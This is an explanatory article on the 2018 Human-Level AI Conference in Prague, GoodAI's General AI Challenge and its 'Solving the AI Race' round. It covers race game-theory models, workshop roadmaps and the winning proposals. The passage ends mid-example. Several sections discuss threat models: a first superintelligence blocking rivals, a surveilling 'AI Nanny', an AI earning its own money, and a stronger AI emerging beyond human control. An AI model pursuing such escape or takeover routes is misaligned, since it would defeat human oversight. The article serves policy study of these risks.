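# AI safety and the AI race at the Human-Level AI Conference 2018 and in GoodAI's General AI Challenge

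## The conference, GoodAI and the worry about an AI race

The Human-Level AI Conference 2018 (HLAI 2018) was held in Prague from 22 to 25 August 2018. Its subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. At the conference, "human-level AI" meant much the same thing. Most of the research talks were about how to build AGI, but a session on Friday 24 August was about how to keep developers from racing one another to build it first. The speakers included prize winners from "Solving the AI Race", a public contest on the same question. The Czech company GoodAI ran the contest, organised the session and was the conference's local host. GoodAI had a stake in the answer because it was also trying to build AGI.

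### Three research meetings and a public track

Tarek Besold, the general chair, combined three existing research meetings to form HLAI. In *Call for Papers for AGI'18, BICA'18, and NeSy'18*, Besold (2018) counted the Prague event as the second HLAI, after one in New York in 2016.

The AGI conference, then in its eleventh edition, is for work on general intelligence. The Artificial General Intelligence Society, which runs it, contrasts this work with "narrow AI", systems for specific, tightly bounded tasks, which most AI researchers had worked on for decades. BICA (Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures) brings together people who design intelligent agents modelled on living brains and minds. NeSy, a workshop on neural-symbolic learning and reasoning, covers ways to combine neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and concepts.

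Judging by titles, safety was a small part of the AGI conference's own programme. AGI-2018's *Schedule* (2018) lists 19 talks, on subjects such as machine vision, language learning and cognitive architectures, and none has "safe" or "safety" in its title. Of the ten posters, one proposed strategies for safe superintelligent systems and another proposed an ethical framework for AI entities. Titles are only a rough guide to content, though, and the call for papers had invited work on what AGI would mean for society, the economy and ecology.

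The Future of AI track, which GoodAI organised for a general audience, covered the wider questions. Technický týdeník, a Czech technical weekly, announced a programme for specialists from 22 to 24 August and one for the public on 24 and 25 August. The venues were the mechanical engineering faculty of the Czech Technical University, the National Technical Library and the Hybernia Theatre. GoodAI also organised two panels, one on investment in AGI and innovation policy and the other titled "AI Race and Societal Impacts".

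According to GoodAI's web page *HLAI Conference*, the event drew over 500 attendees and featured over 40 experts. They came from companies such as Google DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft, from universities, and from public bodies including the United Nations and DARPA, the US military's research agency. A panel at the conference discussed an AI race, and two of the likelier contestants in such a race, Facebook and Microsoft, were among the event's sponsors and partners.

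Many of those present thought AGI was close. Interviewed for *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence* (Velinger, 2018), Olga Afanasjeva, GoodAI's chief operating officer, described an online survey of attendees. Midway through the survey, more than 40 per cent had answered that AGI would arrive within five to ten years. Afanasjeva did not give the number of respondents, and people who travel to an AGI conference are hardly a neutral sample. But the belief that AGI was close helps to explain why a race seemed worth a panel in 2018.

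### GoodAI and the General AI Challenge

Marek Rosa founded GoodAI in January 2014 and put $10 million into it. He had made his money in video games through his studio, Keen Software House, which had a hit with *Space Engineers*. In *The 5 Million Dollar General AI Challenge*, Rosa (2017) recalled reasoning long before that a successful game could pay for research on general AI, while the reverse made no sense. *With $10M invested, Space Engineers dev launches its own AI firm* (Wawro, 2015) reported that GoodAI had 15 computer scientists and engineers at its public launch, and an AI that could play the early video game Pong. By 2017 it had about 20 researchers and engineers in three groups, working on different designs for a general AI.

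In February 2017 GoodAI opened the General AI Challenge, a contest that it planned to run for several years, and promised $5 million in prizes. The company had listed open problems on the way to AGI. In *First round of General AI Challenge just launched*, Rosa (2017) hoped that giving these problems to outside researchers, programmers and hackers would speed up the work and bring in a wider range of approaches. GoodAI might also find some new colleagues through the contest.

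The first round tested gradual learning, the ability to build new skills on old ones so that each new task takes less effort than it would from scratch. Contestants had six months to write an AI agent and train it on practice tasks, each of which drew on skills from earlier ones. The agent exchanged bytes with its environment and had to work out which responses earned a reward. GoodAI then tested the agents on tasks that the contestants had never seen. It cared more about how efficiently an agent learned something new and how well it kept what it had learned before than about a high score on any single task.

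Quartz reported that the contest's framework came from a group at Facebook's AI laboratory, and that two of the group's members, Tomas Mikolov and Marco Baroni, oversaw the competition. According to *Gradual learning*, GoodAI's web page about the round, $30,000 of the $50,000 in prizes was for the best-performing agents and $20,000 was for the ideas that a jury found most promising.

One programmer who commented under Rosa's launch post predicted that nobody would write a program to solve all the tasks, and admitted to failing the simplest practice task by hand. More than 500 people from 56 countries registered, but only 13 entries came in, and no agent completed all the test tasks. On 30 September 2017, Rosa (2017) announced in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* that the jury had chosen no winner. GoodAI split the $7,000 second prize for the best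 idea among four finalists: Dan Barry, a former NASA astronaut with a robotics company; Andrés del Campo Novales, a Microsoft engineer who had worked on his entry on evenings and weekends; Andreas Ipp, a physicist in Vienna; and Susumu Katayama, who researched automatic programming at the University of Miyazaki.

Rosa said that the gradual learning round would continue in 2018, but GoodAI's later summary, *General AI Challenge*, lists only two rounds for the whole project, with 698 registrations and 72 submissions in total. The second round, "Solving the AI Race", paid out $15,000. With the $7,000 from the first, the announced cash prizes came to $22,000, less than 0.5% of the promised fund.

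### The AI Roadmap Institute

GoodAI prepared the second round with the help of the AI Roadmap Institute, a body it had created. It presented the Institute in December 2016 at a workshop in Barcelona during NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The Institute uses "roadmap" to mean a diagram of possible futures that shows states of affairs, actors, decisions and risks. GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* distinguishes research roadmaps, which plot ways of reaching general AI, from safety roadmaps, which explore how to keep humanity safe and what the years after general AI might look like.

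The Institute pursued both interests at about the same time. According to GoodAI's *Events*, the Institute's programme for 10 May 2017 was a talk in Berlin on how to get to general AI fast, and less than three weeks later the Institute held its first workshop on how to avoid a race.

*Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017), the report on that workshop, called the Institute independent. That is hard to reconcile with the Institute's staff list, which GoodAI published and which names Rosa as founder. Jan Feyereisl, the executive director, was a senior research scientist at GoodAI, and almost everyone else on the team also had a GoodAI post. Outsiders such as Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville and Ryota Kanai, who ran the Tokyo company Araya, served as collaborators and advisers. They brought other views into the discussion, but the Institute remained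 the project of one AGI developer.

### The race and its two harms

GoodAI was concerned about an AI race, a competition to be first with very powerful AI in which developers may neglect safety or agreements for the sake of speed. At first the company had AGI in mind. After a second workshop, in Tokyo in October 2017, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote more broadly of a race for "transformative AI", meaning AI, general or specialised, that is powerful enough to change society drastically.

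They named two harms. The first is that developers and other key players ignore or underrate safety procedures, or agreements with one another, to deploy the technology sooner. Safety work takes time, so a developer who does it may lose to one who skips it. The temptation to skip it grows if whoever comes first gains a lead that nobody else can close. The second harm is that a small group keeps the benefits of the technology and most people get none.

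Fixing one of these harms would not necessarily fix the other, since a perfectly safe system could still enrich only its owners, and a developer who meant to share everything could still rush out something dangerous. The worry about sharing came later. After the May workshop, Afanasjeva and colleagues defined the problem as neglected safety and broken agreements, and Rosa did the same when he announced the race contest in September. The Tokyo report listed the distribution of benefits alongside safety, and GoodAI carried both concerns over into the contest brief.

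By its own account, GoodAI was taking part in this race. In February 2017 Rosa wrote that its mission was to develop general AI "as fast as possible", in order to help humanity and understand the universe. A clock in the office counted down the days to general AI. It showed 3,482 when Rosa wrote about it, so it would reach zero around the start of September 2026. The clock was meant to keep the team focused and remind them that time was short. Rosa mentioned it lightheartedly and did not treat it as a forecast. He wrote that he did not know whether AGI would take three years or thirty.

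Eight months later, Rosa and colleagues warned that a race could develop whatever the participants' motives. Their first example was an actor who wants transformative AI "as fast as possible to help humanity", which is almost word for word GoodAI's own mission.

GoodAI could still have been sincere in its worry about a race. In the article about the clock, Rosa also listed problems that the company had yet to solve, including how to postpone or stop an AI's self-improvement once it had begun. He hoped that GoodAI's training environment would make its agents more predictable and bring their values closer to human ones. A company inside the race knows its pressures first-hand, and may find it easier than an outside critic to bring other developers together to talk. But a company with that mission was unlikely to ask whether anyone should be building AGI. In its contest brief, GoodAI took the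 pursuit of powerful AI for granted and asked how to make it less dangerous and share its results more widely.

### From the first workshop to the panel

Fifteen months passed between the first workshop and the Prague panel. The later dates come from the contest's web page (GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*) and two announcements by Rosa (2018), *Launch of "Solving the AI Race" round of the General AI Challenge* and *Solving the AI Race finalists*.

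| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 or 29 May 2017 | The AI Roadmap Institute holds its first race workshop, at GoodAI's office in Prague |
| 13 October 2017 | GoodAI and the Institute hold a workshop at Araya's office in Tokyo |
| 18 January 2018 | GoodAI opens "Solving the AI Race", the second round of the General AI Challenge |
| 18 May 2018 | The contest closes to new entries |
| 18 July 2018 | Rosa announces the prizes and invites the winners to HLAI 2018 |
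| 24 August 2018 | The "AI Race and Societal Impacts" panel meets in Prague |

GoodAI's own sources differ on the first date. Its events page gives 28 May, while Afanasjeva and colleagues give 29 May. Rosa had announced the contest for November 2017 under the name "AI Race Avoidance", but GoodAI postponed it to January so that partners and the public could help design it.

GoodAI and its contestants produced most of the surviving record: two workshop reports, the contest pages, the winners' essays and Rosa's blog posts. The panel is less well documented. Rosa (2018), in *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018*, called it one of his highlights and linked to recordings of all the keynotes and AGI sessions, but only to "a selection" of videos from the race session. Futurism's *hlai conference*, an index page on the technology news site, lists five articles by the reporter Dan Robitzski.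 GoodAI links to one of them as an account of the panel, but that article is about whether researchers should publish work on "evil AI", a narrower question than the race. One of the contest's finalists also wrote an account of the week in Prague for readers who already took the dangers of AGI seriously.

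## What the preparatory workshops concluded about the AI race

Before GoodAI opened its contest, it held two workshops on how an AI race might unfold and what anyone could do about it. Both groups drew on a mathematical model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper acknowledges discussions with several people, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended both workshops.

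### A model of the race

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum µ (mu). It also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

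Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

For example, suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.8, which both teams know, and an enmity of 0.5. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.9, its score is 0.3, so the weaker team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5. The weaker team will take that risk because winning is then worth almost 0.5 to it, while letting the stronger team win is worth 0.45 (half of 0.9).

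To stay ahead, the stronger team has to lower its safety to 0.8. The weaker team would then have to go down to 0.4 to catch up, and at that level winning is worth no more to it than losing. The stronger team therefore stays at 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. In general, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same gap and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would be 60%. With an enmity of 0.5 but a gap of only 0.1, it would be 80%. The danger in these cases comes from a small gap and high enmity, even though neither team wants a disaster.

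The paper also gives formulas for the average risk across all possible team capabilities. The table shows the results for a maximum capability of 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

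More enmity makes the race more dangerous, and in most cases so does adding teams. A higher µ makes it safer, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only when all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, a close second is enough to make the leader cut corners. Even so, public information is sometimes safer than private. With two teams, a µ of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

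In this greatly simplified model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot slow down later, all teams feel the same enmity, losing teams' carelessness harms nobody, and the team with the highest score always wins.

The finding on information depends heavily on that last assumption. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck plays a part, so a lead only raises the chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6 and 99% at 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, the paper's equations for public capabilities give the same results as the original model.

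Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In the example they plotted, public knowledge was safer until decisiveness reached 6, partly because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less. The researchers cited the missile race of the 1950s as a case of dangerous secrecy. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

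### Prague, May 2017

Six people took part in the first workshop, and all of them signed the report. Olga Afanasjeva, Jan Feyereisl, Marek Havrda and Martin Poliak came from GoodAI, Martin Holec from Masaryk University, and Ó hÉigeartaigh from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

Afanasjeva and colleagues started from the strong premise that the first AGI would improve so fast that being first would decide the race and others would struggle to catch up. They cited the Armstrong model on the danger that developers would then neglect safety.

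The group devoted much of its work to drawing roadmaps, using two methods. The first produces a simple timeline, read from top to bottom, with the main actors, actions and risk factors grouped around each state of affairs in different shapes and colours. The group used this method for the period before anyone has AGI. The second produces a branching diagram, in which each point is a state of the world and each link is a decision by a company, a government or a rogue actor. GoodAI had drawn one before the workshop. That diagram begins when a hypothetical company, C1, develops the first AGI. It then follows the company's dilemmas and marks the outcomes in traffic-light colours.

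The group treated the periods before and after the first AGI as separate problems and spent most of its time on the earlier one, because it wanted to prevent a race rather than repair the damage from one. Without agreeing on a date for AGI, it asked what a roadmap would look like if there were a 25% chance of AGI within 15 years and a 75% chance that it would take 15 to 400 years. It also worried that if researchers kept raising false alarms that AGI was near, investors and developers might not believe a later warning that was true.

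The group proposed that developers build trust in small steps. They could first cooperate where little money was at stake, for instance on training talented people or on joint work between safety researchers and industry. Problems such as making AI systems interpretable were a good place to begin, because developers needed to solve them whether they expected AGI soon or in a century. Alliances should admit newcomers, who could take on commitments gradually. The group also imagined an "AI safety helpline", where anyone could get free help from safety researchers without saying who they were or what they were building.

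The helpline fits the Armstrong model fairly well. A developer could learn how to make its system safer without revealing its capability to rivals and thereby tightening the race. The group knew that some kinds of cooperation could backfire, and cited the model on this point too. Free advice would only help developers find out what to do, and those who followed it would still lose time to those who ignored it. The group admitted that it had not yet found an incentive strong enough to sway developers whom nobody knew about.

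### Tokyo, October 2017

The second workshop, which followed a symposium in Tokyo on AI and society, drew a wider group. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership listed 14 participants:

- Marek Rosa and Afanasjeva from GoodAI
- Ryota Kanai, Ayako Fukui and Nicholas Guttenberg from Araya, the host company
- Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin from CSER, and Jaan Tallinn from CSER and the Future of Life Institute
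- Stephen Cave from Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence
- Danit Gal from Peking University and Arisa Ema from the University of Tokyo
- Hiroshi Yamakawa from the Dwango AI Laboratory
- Vlado Bužek from the Slovak Academy of Sciences
- George Musser from the magazine *Scientific American*

The group expected armed forces and big companies to be key players in a race, but nobody on the list came from an army, a government or one of the largest AI companies.

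In Prague the group had assumed that the first AGI would win everything, but in Tokyo this became one of two possible paths. On the winner-takes-all path, one actor has a monopoly on AGI and is years ahead of everyone else. The report's example was Britain, which by 1900 had used its lead in technology to build an empire with about a quarter of the world's land and people. On the "co-evolutionary" path, many actors at a similar level advance step by step, as the Soviet Union and the United States did in the early space race.

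The outcome of the race might depend on the kind of AI developed. If a single AGI changed society swiftly, the race would probably have one winner. A "Swiss Army knife" AGI, made up of many specialised systems, could spread power more evenly by leaving different actors in charge of different parts.

The participants wanted to avoid a winner-takes-all race and hoped to make it "okay to come second". In the Armstrong model, this means lowering enmity. A team that would still do well if it lost has less reason to take safety risks to win.

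Rosa and colleagues did not predict which path would come true. They paired assumptions about AGI with counter-assumptions, so that people could plan for either. The main pairs were these:

| Assumption | Counter-assumption |
|---|---|
| AGI will take a large, well-funded project with a lot of infrastructure | A few key insights will matter most, and small groups could have them |
| AGI will need large datasets | AGI will learn from a few examples, as people do |
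| Limits on money and political influence will keep AGI and its creators under control | AGI could make its own money on the stock market |
| An AI that improves itself will do so steadily or with diminishing returns | Beyond a certain point, self-improvement will speed up into an "intelligence explosion" |
| The shortage of skilled researchers will be the main limit | Funding, computing power and government involvement could also be limits |

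The report's practical advice was to study the race, find incentives to cooperate and build trust by being open about goals and plans. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information on capabilities, because a developer can be open about its aims without revealing how much progress it has made.

Later work makes a stronger case for openness, even about capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The firms race if the risk of disaster is low and hold back to let safety catch up if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Holding back becomes harder when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices.

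### The 15-year guess

The Tokyo report assumed that companies in 2017 were racing only to build better narrow AI and to hire the people who could make it. It also assumed that "at some point (possibly 15 years)", which would be around 2032, the world would enter a widely recognised, winner-takes-all race for an AGI that could improve itself. One counter-assumption was that the race would still be incremental by then.

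People recognised a race much sooner, at least in the United States. In 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and describe a widespread American belief that the country is in a race with China.

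Self-improvement has also begun. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he warned that commercial pressure could produce a race to the bottom and called on companies to slow down. The heads of rival companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, soon agreed publicly, according to *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* in The Times of Israel.

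It is much less clear whether the winner will take all. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, points out that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely even if American ones reached superintelligence first. The guess about when people would recognise a race for self-improving AI was about six years too late, and by late 2026 it was still unclear whether there would be a single winner. Of the paired assumptions, the one about large, expensive projects has held up well, as American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

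Cooperation has gone less well than workshop participants hoped. In late September 2026, six American AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

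Amodei's plan partly resembles the gradual approach from Prague. It starts with a step that one company can take alone, giving outside evaluators permanent access, then moves to agreements between companies and later between governments. The resemblance does not mean that the workshops influenced the plan. GoodAI published both workshop reports before the end of 2017, too early to record whether any developer took their advice.

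### Avoid the race or guide it?

At the Tokyo workshop, some participants disagreed with the project's title, "AI Race Avoidance". They argued that competition is natural, helps people focus and brings out the best solutions, so a race might be a useful stimulus that people should manage or guide instead of avoiding. Participants also warned that too much compromise could produce a result that nobody wanted and that was too weak to matter. Some feared that alarming press coverage would lead to excessive regulation, which developers might ignore, much as banning alcohol or gambling can drive it underground.

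Rosa and colleagues did not record who made this argument or how many agreed. The idea was not new. Both reports' reading lists include a 2016 article by Edward Geist, who thought it was already too late to stop an AI arms race and wanted to manage it instead.

Competition often improves products, but mostly when customers can judge the quality and the maker bears the consequences of its failures. Neither condition holds in the Armstrong model, where the first team to finish wins whatever its safety level and everyone suffers if its system fails. For a race to be useful, developers would have to compete on safety as well as speed. Anthropic tried to bring this about through what Amodei calls a "race to the top". By September 2026 he had concluded that this was not enough and that companies also needed to slow down. His change of mind counts against relying on guidance alone, although he still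 wants the race to the top to continue.

Two of the Tokyo participants, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, had a different concern, that talk of a race could itself do harm. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), dated 15 November 2017, a month after the workshop, discusses the growing use of race rhetoric. It examines the risks of this rhetoric and looks for more collaborative ways to develop AI, according to CSER's *Best Paper Award*. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, and Transformer quotes him as calling the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", because countries that believe in it may start such a race.

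A public contest about the AI race could spread the same idea. The Tokyo report answered that if a race was already happening, silence would achieve nothing, and open discussion would build trust and bring in people from other fields.

GoodAI accepted the case for guiding the race, at least in how it described the contest. The Tokyo report still used the title "AI Race Avoidance" but said the name would probably change, because the organisers were "not proposing to avoid the race" but to guide it or reduce its dangers. The contest opened as "Solving the AI Race", which contestants could take to mean stopping the race, slowing it down or making it safer.

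## The contest: rules, judging and the six winning proposals

Individuals and teams from any field could enter the contest. GoodAI accepted policies that someone could act on at once, answers to narrower questions about the AI race, frameworks for analysing it, roadmaps, proposals for doctoral research, and "meta-solutions", meaning better ways to approach the whole problem. GoodAI mainly wanted to find ways to reduce the risks of a race, but it also wanted to raise awareness and collect as many different ideas as possible.

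Each entry needed an English summary of no more than two pages. Contestants could add a longer text with no length limit, and by entering they gave GoodAI permission to publish their work. The contest drew 194 registrations from 41 countries and 59 entries. That is about 30 entries per 100 registrations, compared with fewer than three in the gradual learning round, presumably because a two-page summary is much easier to finish than a learning agent.

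### Scoring the entries

GoodAI's team read all the entries and drew up an anonymous shortlist. The judges then gave each shortlisted entry a score from 0 to 3 on five criteria:

- **Impact:** how much it could improve the chances of a good future for humanity
- **Feasibility:** how practical it would be to carry out
- **Acceptance:** how likely the people and organisations involved were to agree to it, for instance by making a public pledge
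- **Integrity:** how ethical it was, ideally putting nobody at a disadvantage and allowing for different values
- **Novelty:** whether anyone had suggested it before

*GoodAI launches "Solving the AI Race" round of the General AI Challenge* (Danaylov, 2018) had mentioned only impact and feasibility at the launch in January. Acceptance was a sensible addition, since an agreement that developers refuse to sign achieves nothing. But it can conflict with impact, because a leading developer has good reason to reject a rule strict enough to slow it down.

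GoodAI named five judges: Danit Gal of Keio University, who had attended the Tokyo workshop; Roman Yampolskiy; Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology; Rodolfo Rosini, a partner at the start-up investor Zeroth.ai; and Marek Rosa. They scored the entries separately, to avoid influencing one another, and then met to count the scores. GoodAI announced the winners without publishing the scores.

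In 2017 GoodAI planned a second jury of business people, but the published judging procedure does not mention one. The 17-member advisory board that Rosa listed at the launch included employees of Facebook, Microsoft and Tencent, but none of them became judges. The panel therefore had to estimate what large AI developers would accept without having a member from one.

### The six prizes

GoodAI's *Round results* gives a muddled list of winners. David Klimek appears in both prize groups, the first time with the biography of another winner, David Denkenberger. Taken literally, the list gives four prizes of $3,000 and three of $2,000, a total of $18,000. Rosa had announced three of each, for the promised total of $15,000. Gordon Worley, one of the winners, posted a list on the forum LessWrong that also has three of each.

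| Prize | Winners | Subject of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | Kesavan Athimoolam | Reducing the problems of the AI race |
| $3,000 | Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger | A classification of global solutions for AI safety |
| $3,000 | Ehrik Aldana | A theory of international coordination on AI |
| $2,000 | David Klimek | A framework for managing the risks of AI and AGI |
| $2,000 | Gordon Worley | Self-regulation by AGI developers |
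| $2,000 | Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho | A guild for AI engineers |

Turchin and Denkenberger, Aldana, and Worley also published their work elsewhere. The other three essays are hard to find, although GoodAI's results page lists a PDF for each. Little is known about them beyond their titles and their authors' biographies.

Athimoolam, a freelancer, was trying to build a safe AGI modelled on the brain and believed that the deep learning of the time would not lead to AGI. Klimek was a business consultant with a computer science degree from Charles University in Prague. Stuttard, a screenwriter and novelist living in Prague, was a member of the Writers' Guild of Great Britain. He wrote the entry on an engineers' guild with Slabukho, a student of science fiction writing. These details do not show how Athimoolam or Klimek proposed to reduce the risks, or what powers the engineers' guild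 would have had.

### Making every AI safe

Most work on AI safety tries to make one particular AI safe, for example by giving it good values or confining it. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call such methods local solutions. They do not protect anyone from a dangerous AI that somebody else builds without them. The essay sorts global solutions, which have to cover every AI on Earth, into four groups, mainly by how many superintelligent AIs (AIs well above human level) there would be.

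| Group | How it would work | A main objection |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Countries ban AI or restrict something scarce that it needs, such as the world's 200 or so chip factories | Enforcement would take something close to a world government |
| One AI | The first superintelligent AI stops anyone from building another | Stopping another country's AI could be an act of war, and that country might strike first |
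| Many AIs | AIs watch and restrain one another, much as an immune system contains a cancer | The openness that lets many teams keep up could also help a reckless one |
| Humans inside AI | AI develops from digital copies of human minds, or from people linked to computers | A stronger AI could emerge inside the system and no longer need the humans |

One example from the second group is AGI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny". The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people and would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to keep order while researchers worked out how to build something better. Critics replied that making the Nanny safe would require solving almost all the problems of making a superintelligence safe. Turchin and Denkenberger thought a weaker Nanny might avoid this difficulty by relying on a huge store of knowledge instead of great intelligence, and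 by being too large and opaque to improve itself. They hoped to find a level of ability at which it could police AI research but people could still control it.

The essay also lists 14 ways to influence a race, including changing the number of teams, lowering enmity and weakening developers' belief that the winner will take everything. Some could easily backfire. For example, linking self-improving AI with cranks, as has happened to UFO research, might reduce its funding, but Turchin and Denkenberger thought it would probably damage safety work too.

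A classification has an obvious weakness as a contest entry because it does not tell anyone what to do. Turchin and Denkenberger stated that discussing a solution did not mean advocating it. They went further in a later version, written with Brian Patrick Green of Santa Clara University. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019) argues that people should choose a local method partly by how safely it could spread to the whole world. It rejects a ban because humanity would lose the benefits of AI and the pressure to build it is too strong.

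One method they prefer is Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services", in which many narrow tools together do the work of a superintelligence and no single AI pursues goals of its own. Another is to sell safety as a service, like antivirus software. A developer might well buy a proven way to make an AI do what its owner wants, but an owner with selfish or dangerous aims could buy it too. They also acknowledge that Drexler's services could turn into the independent AI his plan is meant to avoid, because tools become more efficient when they can act for themselves.

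### Two countries and an agreement

Aldana expected governments to take control of the most powerful AI, either by developing it or by closely regulating friendly companies, and thought the United States and China were the most likely to do so first. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (Aldana, 2018), published in the Yale Review of International Studies, examines when two such countries would keep to an agreement on developing AI safely.

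Each country can cooperate, or it can defect by building its own AI outside the agreement. Its payoff is the benefit it expects minus the harm it expects. Cooperating countries share the benefit of a joint effort, but each bears the full harm if something goes wrong. A country that defects alone still gets its share, plus the expected benefit of its own project, which puts both countries at further risk. If both defect, there is no joint effort, and each country's payoff is the expected benefit of its own project minus the expected harm from both projects.

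In one of Aldana's examples, each country thinks its own AI project would be equally likely to do good (a payoff of 10) or harm (a payoff of −9). A joint project would have a 90% chance of doing good and a 10% chance of doing harm, and the countries would split the benefit equally.

- If both cooperate, each gets 0.9 × 10 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.6.
- If one defects, its own project adds 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 9 = 0.5, so it gets 4.1. The other country faces an extra expected harm of 4.5 and ends up with −0.9.
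- If both defect, each gets 5 − 4.5 − 4.5 = −4.

Each country therefore does better by cheating if its partner cooperates. But if the partner cheats, cooperating (−0.9) is still better than joining the race (−4). Game theorists call this game Chicken. Aldana chose other numbers to produce three more games. The table gives the first country's payoffs in each.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only this country defects | Only the other defects | Both defect |
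|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3.2 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Deadlock | 3.1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Chicken | 3.6 | 4.1 | −0.9 | −4.0 |
| "Stag Hunt" | 0.2 | −4.8 | −4.9 | −10.1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each country does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. In Deadlock, they prefer a race to an agreement, so negotiating is of little use until one of them sees the stakes differently.

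The most important factor in this model is the value a country places on its own project after subtracting the possible harm. If that value is negative and the agreement's value is positive, the country never gains by defecting. This is why Aldana suggests convincing leaders and the public that AI could be catastrophic. In the Chicken example, if the damage from a harmful AI rises from 9 to 11, the value of a separate project falls from 0.5 to −0.5. Each country then does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. Similarly, a later model from RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that incentives will favour speed until there are ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the global risks.

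But the model is too optimistic about trust. In a real Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, so a hunter who expects the other to leave should leave too. Aldana's formulas let a country collect its full share of the joint benefits even after its partner has defected. With the numbers in his "Stag Hunt", a country should keep cooperating even if it is certain that the other will cheat. The model therefore leaves out one of the main obstacles to a real agreement, that a country may want to cooperate but not dare to. Aldana does address this problem in his practical advice, where he urges leaders to show peaceful intentions and negotiate before the opportunity passes.

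Aldana was more concerned that nobody could measure the quantities in his formulas. Even a government would struggle to put a number on its hopes and fears about AI. He argued that imperfect estimates were still worth having. He also acknowledged that a third country might join the race, and that his model does not cover countries facing the same choice repeatedly.

### A $2 trillion penalty

Worley wanted AGI developers to regulate themselves through a voluntary body, as American doctors and lawyers do through their professional associations. The body could certify developers' safety work and direct money to safety research. Because it would not belong to any one company or country, it might also bring rivals together.

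Worley, in *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* (2018), explains the need for such a body with an example. Two companies each spend $1 trillion on developing AGI, for a market worth $4 trillion. If one wins outright, it makes a $3 trillion profit and the other loses its $1 trillion. If they tie, they split the market and make a $1 trillion profit each.

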